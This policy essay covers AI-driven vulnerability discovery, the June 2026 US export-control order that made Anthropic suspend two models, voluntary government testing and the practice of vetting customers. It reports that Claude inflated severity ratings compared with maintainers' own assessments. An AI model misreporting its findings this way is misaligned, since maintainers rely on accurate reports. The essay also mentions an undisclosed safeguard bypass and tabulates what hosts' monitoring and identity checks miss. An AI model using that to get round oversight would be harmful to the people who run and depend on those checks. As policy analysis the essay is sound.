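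A newsletter called AINews named the episode "Black October", and the name spread to general outlets such as The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026). The name covers several kinds of failure. The list in Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) includes flaws in GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code, and in musl, a basic Linux library, as well as Linux flaws that somebody accidentally posted in the wrong group chat. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter, adds a release of the AI tool LiteLLM that contained a password stealer, and a certificate authority that had used trivially weak keys. Patches can repair PHP and GitLab but do not recover stolen passwords, and a faster search for flaws would not have stopped someone from tampering with a release.

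The outages of 11 to 17 November had a weaker connection with AI. They affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, while a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in November that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Only the NSA's outage was attributed to repairs, by the director of national intelligence, who said it resulted from patching flaws that AI had found. This is evidence that hurried patching can disrupt an organisation, but not that it caused the other outages.

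### Reports that cost more than they help

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, an open-source tool that transfers data for a vast number of programs and devices. By early November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose details were public, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Checking false reports takes time that maintainers could spend on real ones.

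Anthropic's dashboard gives a much better figure, with outside security firms confirming 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix. It also excludes the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without this check, many of them because maintainers had asked for everything. Severity ratings also cause friction. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

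VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. It suggests that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. The Cyber Resilience Act could lead to more duplicates, because if a hundred manufacturers discover the same flaw in the image library, each must report it to the same volunteers. A steward could collect these reports and pass on one tested fix.

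Staged disclosure is the most direct remedy for the backlog. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a manageable pace. But for reports made from 1 January 2027, the policy cuts the usual disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress.

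People who work on open-source security disagree about whether to handle flaws faster. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn small public clues into working exploits, so projects must release patches faster (as reported in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, replies that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. Madhavapeddy is right about the danger, but a shorter deadline for patches will help only if finders send fewer reports at a time, each with proof that the flaw is real and a working patch.

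### Too few people to write and review patches

In its May update, which longform.social quotes, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic also says that human review on its own side is the step that limits how much it can report.

In October Anthropic offered maintainers another option. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free, regular scans by the company's strongest models for projects that ask for them. Maintainers get the same view of their code that a well-equipped attacker might have, and can choose when to look. But they also take over sorting real flaws from false ones. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts think repair is still the bottleneck when more defenders have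 such models.

This weakens a common argument for restricting a model that is good at hacking, which is that a delay lets defenders repair their software first. The delay helps only if maintainers can write patches in that time.

Quintin argues for funding open source, and money is the best remedy for a shortage of maintainers because it can pay people to review reports, test patches and look after old versions. So far, much of the support has gone to finding flaws. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits can help with writing patches, but they can't be used to pay the people who check them.

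Making volunteers liable for flaws would probably reduce the number of maintainers. Someone who earns nothing from a library could avoid the risk by taking it down or abandoning it. The EU avoids this problem by putting the duty on manufacturers, which also gives them a reason to pay for repairs to the libraries they depend on.

### Patches that fail or never reach users

A patch can break the software it is meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Organisations usually reduce this risk by installing an update on a few machines first, but a three-day deadline leaves little time to watch for problems. CISA's option of taking a system offline helps an agency with a public website, but a hospital may not be able to switch off a scanner for a week.

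Many organisations make the opposite mistake and wait too long to install patches. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Tenable, which sells security software, says Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the share of tracked flaws that organisations fully fixed fell in 2025, from 38 per cent the year before. The Firefox experiment showed that attackers may need less than an hour to build an exploit from a published patch.

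Automatic updates help these users, but searching for more flaws or giving maintainers more money does not. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to turn on automatic updates by default where they suit the product, while letting users opt out. That should work well for phones and browsers, but less well for industrial machines whose owners have to test every change.

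Liability gives manufacturers another reason to provide updates. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer may have to compensate people injured because its product lacked a security update. If the manufacturer provided the update, a court can reduce the compensation for an injured person who carelessly failed to install it. The volunteers who wrote the library normally owe no compensation, since they do not supply it commercially.

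## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign access to two closed models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export controls were designed for goods and information that leave the country or that someone hands to a foreigner, but a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

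### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*). The two share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of the safeguards lifted (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

Within days the government heard that someone had found a way past the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the method and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein, the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic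 said that the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

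Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. The programmer Simon Willison had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It logged the first failure at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

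On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not cover Fable 5, the version the public had been using.

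A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

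### Control by private letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement as soon as the company receives it, without public comment, and Commerce does not publish the text. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce often follows them with a public rule.

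The Defense, State and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not review the Anthropic letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need their approval (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such evaluations.

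Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The objection is much stronger here than for chips, because a letter about one Chinese customer affects a seller and a buyer, while this order, by Anthropic's account, took away a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people.

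Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had already written to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what standard Commerce had applied, what Anthropic would have to do to have the order lifted, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. The last question matters because Commerce could not have used such an order to withdraw an open-weight model with the same ability.

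### Two powers made for narrower orders

The June letter cited two legal powers. One is in the section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. 4817). Subsection (b)(1), as FindLaw prints it, lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does.

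But Commerce can use this power only on technology that the government has already identified through a process set out in the same section. Several departments must take part and allow a period for public comment. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether a control would hold back American developers, and whether the control would work. The government has not pointed to any such process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on a long list of emerging technologies that included AI, but asking whether to control a whole field does not identify a particular technology within it. Kessler's answer does not show that the process took place either, because it was only about approving letters.

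The section also requires Commerce to consider which countries are already under export restrictions, who will use the technology, and for what. The order gave no visible sign that Commerce had considered these factors, since it treated a Canadian programmer the same as a North Korean one.

The other power, 15 CFR 744.22(b), concerns foreign military intelligence. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the agency send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for, or diverted to, a "military-intelligence end use". The risk must involve Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or an embargoed country such as Iran, or one of their military intelligence organisations. The regulation lists the main organisations, including Russia's GRU.

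A capable hacking model would interest the GRU, and Mayer Brown accepts that public reports gave Commerce some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation defines the prohibited use narrowly, as developing, making, operating or maintaining military items that support an intelligence organisation's work. Commerce would therefore have to connect the model to such an item, and showing that a spy might ask the model for help would not be enough.

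The risk of diversion is the government's best argument for restricting access beyond countries like Russia, but it does not explain why nationality should decide who needs a licence. A GRU officer could easily evade a ban limited to Russia by opening an account through a company in France. But he could just as easily use an American accomplice, whom the letter left free to use both models. The risk might justify checks on suspicious customers in any country.

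Officials reviewing a licence application under section 744.22 start from a presumption that they will refuse it, so Anthropic could not expect to keep its foreign customers by applying for licences.

### What leaves the server

Both powers apply only to the export, re-export or transfer of something that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover. Their definition of an export, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, known as a deemed export.

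If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the model processes her prompt on a server and sends back only the summary. The weights stay on the server, and she cannot copy them. Unless the EAR control the summary itself, nothing they control has left the United States.

When a Canadian uses Fable 5 in Chicago, the legal question is whether Anthropic has "released" technology or source code to her. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when someone shares the technology in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or code, so the essay argues that calling their use a release would be a considerable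 stretch.

The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover compiled programs, or object code. A company may give a foreign employee in California a copy of a compiled program, even though a skilled engineer could recover part of the source code from it. Using a hosted model gives a person much less than that. The exception applies only inside the United States, since sending compiled software abroad is an ordinary export.

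Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the published exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5. That seems wrong, since Anthropic had let people use the model but kept the model itself secret.

### Three opinions on cloud services

BIS had answered similar questions about cloud computing three times before. In a January 2009 opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that the EAR do not cover renting out computing power over the internet, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

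The 2011 opinion concerned foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's machines and might see controlled data that customers store there. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the cloud company needs no deemed-export licence for the technicians because it is not the exporter of its customers' data. The opinion gives Anthropic little help with its own foreign engineers, because they may work directly with weights that Anthropic owns.

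BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) is the opinion closest to the case of a hosted model. A company had asked about customers who use all of a program's functions on its server but never download it. The opinion found that this involved no export of software and so required no licence, even when foreign government officials used encryption software that was otherwise restricted. Latham & Watkins credit the opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly without having to treat every session as a possible export.

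The three opinions do not settle the question, because each covers one company's facts and an agency can change its position. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised the 2014 opinion as too literal, because a foreigner who runs a photo editor on an American server uses it just as she would use a copy on her own computer. The 2014 opinion also says that there "may be export of technology" when someone uses hosted software, but it does not explain in which cases.

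These services also differ from a language model. The company in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were computing, and BIS treated the customers as responsible for the results, whereas a model's developer supplies the knowledge in the reply. Still, a secret letter to one company is a poor way to abandon opinions that had been in place for years, that companies had built their businesses on, and that BIS still had on its website at the end of June.

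The 2009 opinion also mentions a power better suited to hosted access. Americans need a licence to provide services that they know will help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if they export nothing. BIS has since extended this rule to support for military intelligence in the countries that section 744.22 covers. Commerce could have used the rule to bar Anthropic from serving the GRU without deciding whether a model's reply is an export, but it could not have used the rule to cut off Canada.

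### Distillation and controlled replies

The best argument for treating access as a transfer is distillation, since a laboratory that trains on enough of a model's replies can acquire much of the model's ability without seeing its weights. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek did this to its models. The government could argue that guarding the weights while leaving the API open makes little sense if a Chinese laboratory can take a model's abilities through the API.

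This describes the risk persuasively, but it doesn't justify cutting off every foreign user, as the June order does. Distillation takes far more exchanges than a lawyer needs to have one contract summarised. Harvard Law Review adds that the law already tolerates a similar danger with compiled programs, whose source code an expert may be able to reconstruct. The distillation argument supports limits on bulk use, or a licence for customers who query a model on the scale that distillation needs.

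A more promising argument concerns the model's outputs. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could meet this definition, such as an answer that helps someone build tools for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the difficulty over release, because the model clearly sends the answer to the user. A company that emailed the same instructions to the same person might need a licence, and it should not matter that a model wrote them.

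This works only for particular answers, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified the items for which the models were supposed to be necessary. The letter also restricted the whole of each model, including answers nobody had yet requested. Even for hacking tools, the ordinary rules would let a company send controlled technology to most customers in Canada without applying for a licence.

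Commerce might also cite section 734.19 of the EAR, which covers passwords and other "access information". BIS's *Part 734* requires permission to pass on such information if the sender knows that it will lead to an unauthorised release of technology or software. A customer's API key resembles a password, but it gives access only to the service, not to the weights. The section would therefore apply only if using the service itself counted as a release, which Commerce would still have to show.

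| What Commerce might treat as exported | Whom a control would reach | How well the rules support it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives the file, including some foreign employees | Well for copies sent abroad; doubtful inside the United States if weights count as compiled software |
| A particular reply | A foreign user who receives controlled information | Plausibly, if Commerce says which information it controls |
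| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the user receives neither the model nor its code |

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes a different case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless presents the order as the cautious choice, because officials who fear that a bypass will give foreigners dangerous abilities should stop access first and examine the technical dispute afterwards. That is a good reason to act by letter rather than wait for a public rule. But urgency does not turn a service into an export, and an emergency power over hosted models would need its own legal basis.

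Treasury's sanctions powers come closer to covering foreign access to closed models. US sanctions on Russia already prohibit certain cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review, so these powers can apply to a service regardless of what crossed the border. However, they require a declared emergency with a foreign source, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Berman Amendment's exemption for informational materials might also be an obstacle.

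### The Remote Access Security Act

The House had already passed a bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the Anthropic letter. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips they are barred from buying.

The House text (Congressional Record, 2026) would let Commerce regulate "remote access" as well as exports. The term means a foreign person's use of an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Software on an American server counts as an item, so the definition seems to cover a foreigner who uses Fable 5, whether in Toronto or in Chicago. The bill would restrict nothing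 until Commerce wrote regulations, and Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about them.

The Senate's version, S. 3519, is much narrower. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* describes a power over "foreign persons of concern", such as people and companies from China, who use cloud infrastructure from outside the United States. Infrastructure here means rented computing power, but not finished software that a company runs for its customers. The Senate bill would therefore allow limits on a Chinese laboratory's use of rented chips but would not have supported the June order. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends a broader definition of cloud infrastructure.

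Critics of the order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". His Democratic colleague Gabe Amo said more carefully that the laws do not *explicitly* cover remote access. Courts give limited weight to what members say about a bill that has not become law, and Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt about what existing law covers. Still, the bill is awkward for the government because it would add the words Commerce needed for its June letter.

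FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed both versions on 25 June, while they were still before Congress. Commerce's November rule has since dealt with part of the chip problem by putting conditions on chips when they are shipped to a foreign data centre. That method doesn't work for a model that runs on a server in Virginia, because nothing is shipped. Commerce would still have to show that using the model counts as an export, or wait for Congress.

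### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, was the first company to challenge the order in court. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, and asked the judge to set the order aside. Anthropic is not a party to the case. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company also planned to seek an injunction while the case continued.

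Legion argues that Commerce went beyond the 2018 Act and that no entry on the control list covers access to a hosted model. Entry 4E091, which covers closed models' weights, was still in the regulations but was not being enforced, and the June letter did not rely on it. The entry would not have helped the government much, because it controlled transfers of weights and not use of the model.

The complaint also says that Fable 5 and its replies are informational materials under the Berman Amendment. The amendment limits sanctions, not ordinary export controls, but section 4817 bars Commerce from using its power over emerging technologies on anything the amendment protects. If a court accepted that a model's replies qualify, only one of the letter's two legal bases, section 744.22, would remain.

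Legion faces two obstacles regardless of the merits of its case. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual kind of court review, so Legion would need either a constitutional claim or proof that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers, and courts seldom find that an agency has done so. The government also withdrew the order a week after the filing, before any reported ruling, and judges usually dismiss a request to block an order that no longer exists. Legion could reply that the government should not escape review by withdrawing an order it openly reserves the right to reimpose.

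So the central question remains open, and the government can still use the threat. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS could restrict the models of companies that bypass the voluntary route in the June executive order. A developer that defied such a letter would risk criminal penalties while relying on an untested argument.

### Whom the order cut off

The speed of the shutdown is the best argument for hosted access if a government wants to stop the use of a dangerous model. Anthropic ended nearly everyone's use of Fable 5 in an evening and restored it when the dispute was over, but nobody could have done either with Kimi K3.

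The order was far less successful at separating foreign users from others. Anthropic's customers include companies that build its models into their own products, and a single API key may serve thousands of people with whom Anthropic has no direct contact. Greenberg Traurig notes that a foreign employee can reach a model through a sales platform or a coding tool that passes requests on automatically. To comply without shutting the models down for everyone, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship and immigration status of its own users and of its customers' users. It had no system for checking this information and one evening to comply.

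As a result, Americans lost a product that the letter still allowed them to use. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the two models while testing them, according to The Next Web, and more than 100 security researchers objected that the shutdown was hampering defensive work. The results would hardly have been better if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written. Its foreign engineers could not have helped repair the safeguards that worried the government, while an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5.

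## Voluntary testing, trusted partners and customer checks

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary procedure for releasing powerful models. Under section 3, a developer can show a model to the government, and then to selected organisations, before offering it to the public. This works only while the developer controls who uses the model.

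### Section 3 of the June order

The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no limit on how long these partners may have the model before the public does.

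The NSA's role is a change from earlier practice. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements to show early models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body within the Commerce Department. The NSA knows more about hacking than most civilian agencies, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

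Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only that section, and section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, so Commerce could use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text. A developer could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

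### The first 20 users of GPT-5.6 Sol

Staged access began before officials had designed the voluntary framework. On 26 June OpenAI released its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller ones to a few organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited access at the government's request and shared the participants' names with the government. The Next Web reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 participants. According to Park's *The Federal Gate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer".

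The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

The selection favoured OpenAI's established business customers. OpenAI limited the preview to organisations with an OpenAI account representative and offered no public application or waiting list (*A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*). Security professionals whose identity OpenAI had already checked for the Trusted Access for Cyber programme did not qualify automatically. This is a poor way to choose defenders, because a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may need the model more than a large company does. The twelve-day preview probably gave participants little commercial advantage, but longer previews of every new model could give them a lasting one.

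Steptoe notes that the list was not public, so outsiders could not check the choices. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect. The government could publish its selection criteria at once. It has a better reason to withhold the names than the criteria during a preview, since attackers could use the names to choose whose accounts to steal, but it could release them afterwards.

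The Center also calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so "voluntary" overstates how free its choice was. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", partly because the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners.

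Allied countries have the least certain position. When Axios described the framework that followed in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. An attack on a British or Japanese bank can spread to American ones, so leaving allies out would weaken the defence that early access is meant to provide.

### The unpublished August framework

White House staff presented the voluntary framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' sources, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. Developers would keep the model in a high-security environment during the government's 30 days, log everyone who used it, and limit their own employees' access. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible,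 which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. That wording does not protect the decision to release a model. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models.

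The current limit to closed models spares publishers of open weights some work, but it does not necessarily help them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

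Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction is sound, because developers could use published test questions to train their models to pass or fail, but publishing the eligibility rules and deadlines would reveal nothing about hacking. The framework was still secret five weeks later, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release it.

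### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of control:

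- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

These commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Mascellino mentions no exception for open weights. Nvidia is a leading American publisher of open-weight models, and OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b. If either company released a frontier model openly, the accord would seem to cover its training and the decision to publish. An auditor could examine the tests run before release, but the promised deployment controls would have little effect on downloaded copies.

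The accord creates no legal duty and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it might still pursue a company that advertised its compliance and then broke its promises.

In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

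Some proposals would replace these promises with law. The accord itself accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A Senate bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the NSA at least 21 days of access to frontier models (King & Spalding, *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*). Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, called in December for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

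### What a host can learn about its customers

Once a closed model is on sale, the developer relies on its own checks to keep dangerous users out, and each check stops some of them but misses others.

| Control | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Who opened the account and, for a company, who owns it | A stolen identity, or the customer's own users |
| Verified access for security work | Whether the applicant really works in security | A professional who abuses the access, or an intruder using the account |
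| Regional block | Where a connection appears to come from | The user's nationality, or a disguised location |
| Usage monitoring | Suspicious requests, and patterns across an account | Work that somebody splits among several accounts or providers |
| Account removal | Nothing new; it stops an account the host already suspects | The same person returning under another name |

Verified access matters most for hacking, because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that only approved users could use (Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026)). Approved users get fuller help, and the host knows whom to investigate if the work turns out to be an attack.

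OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests and added classifiers, programs that check for signs of misuse as the model writes. In higher-risk cases, a classifier can pause the reply while a larger model reviews the conversation. If the larger model classifies the reply as unacceptable, the user never receives it. A warning can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations, which may distinguish a persistent attacker from a researcher who asked one alarming question. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes block legitimate work.

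Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, since the host has to examine what they write. OpenAI says it is working with business customers on detection that reveals less of their data and on safety controls they can operate themselves.

### Proposals to make customer checks compulsory

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes "know your customer" rules for AI, similar to those that require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. Providers would check who was obtaining frontier-scale computing power or unusually broad access to high-risk abilities, who ultimately controlled that access, and whether later activity suggested serious misuse. Governments would agree on common minimum standards so that a customer refused by providers in one country could not buy from providers in another.

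In January 2024, Commerce proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models with potentially dangerous abilities. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* argues that such duties could spread to companies that sell access to models through an API. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it would benefit if they did.

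Microsoft's focus on large or unusually risky customers is sensible, because checking everyone's identity would burden millions of people who use AI for ordinary tasks. But it would miss most users of open-weight models. A cloud company that checked only its largest customers would not notice someone renting the roughly 20 chips needed to hold Kimi K3, and no cloud company would be involved if the user owned the chips.

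### Distillation through ordinary accounts

Distillation is hard to spot because each request can look harmless on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without arousing suspicion. The host therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or similar prompts.

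Developers' contracts commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the replies they receive. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, but the terms do not bind anyone who never agreed to them, such as a laboratory that buys replies from someone else. An American developer may also struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are all in China.

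**Computer misuse.** A customer with an account has permission to use the service, so after *Van Buren*, breaking a rule on how to use the replies is probably not unauthorised access. The claim is stronger if the host has banned the laboratory and the laboratory returns. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

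**Trade secrets.** A developer's private weights can be a trade secret, but the replies it sells to the public are not, and federal law lets people reverse-engineer a product they obtained honestly. Using false accounts to get the replies weakens that defence. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website, and the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anybody could look up a single quote. A developer could make the same argument about millions of replies, though a model distilled from them imitates the original without reproducing its weights.

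Under export law, the US Commerce Department can add a foreign laboratory to the Entity List, which would restrict its supply of American chips without a lawsuit or a hearing in a Chinese court. This would punish the laboratory but might not bar it from using a hosted model, because it is unsettled whether a model's reply counts as an export.

Contract law is therefore the most useful remedy against a competitor in the United States, and the Entity List is the most useful against one abroad. Neither can undo the copying, so detecting the linked accounts early is more useful than winning a case years later. If the laboratory that copied the model publishes its new model's weights, anyone will be able to use abilities that the original developer kept behind an API.

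### Stolen weights

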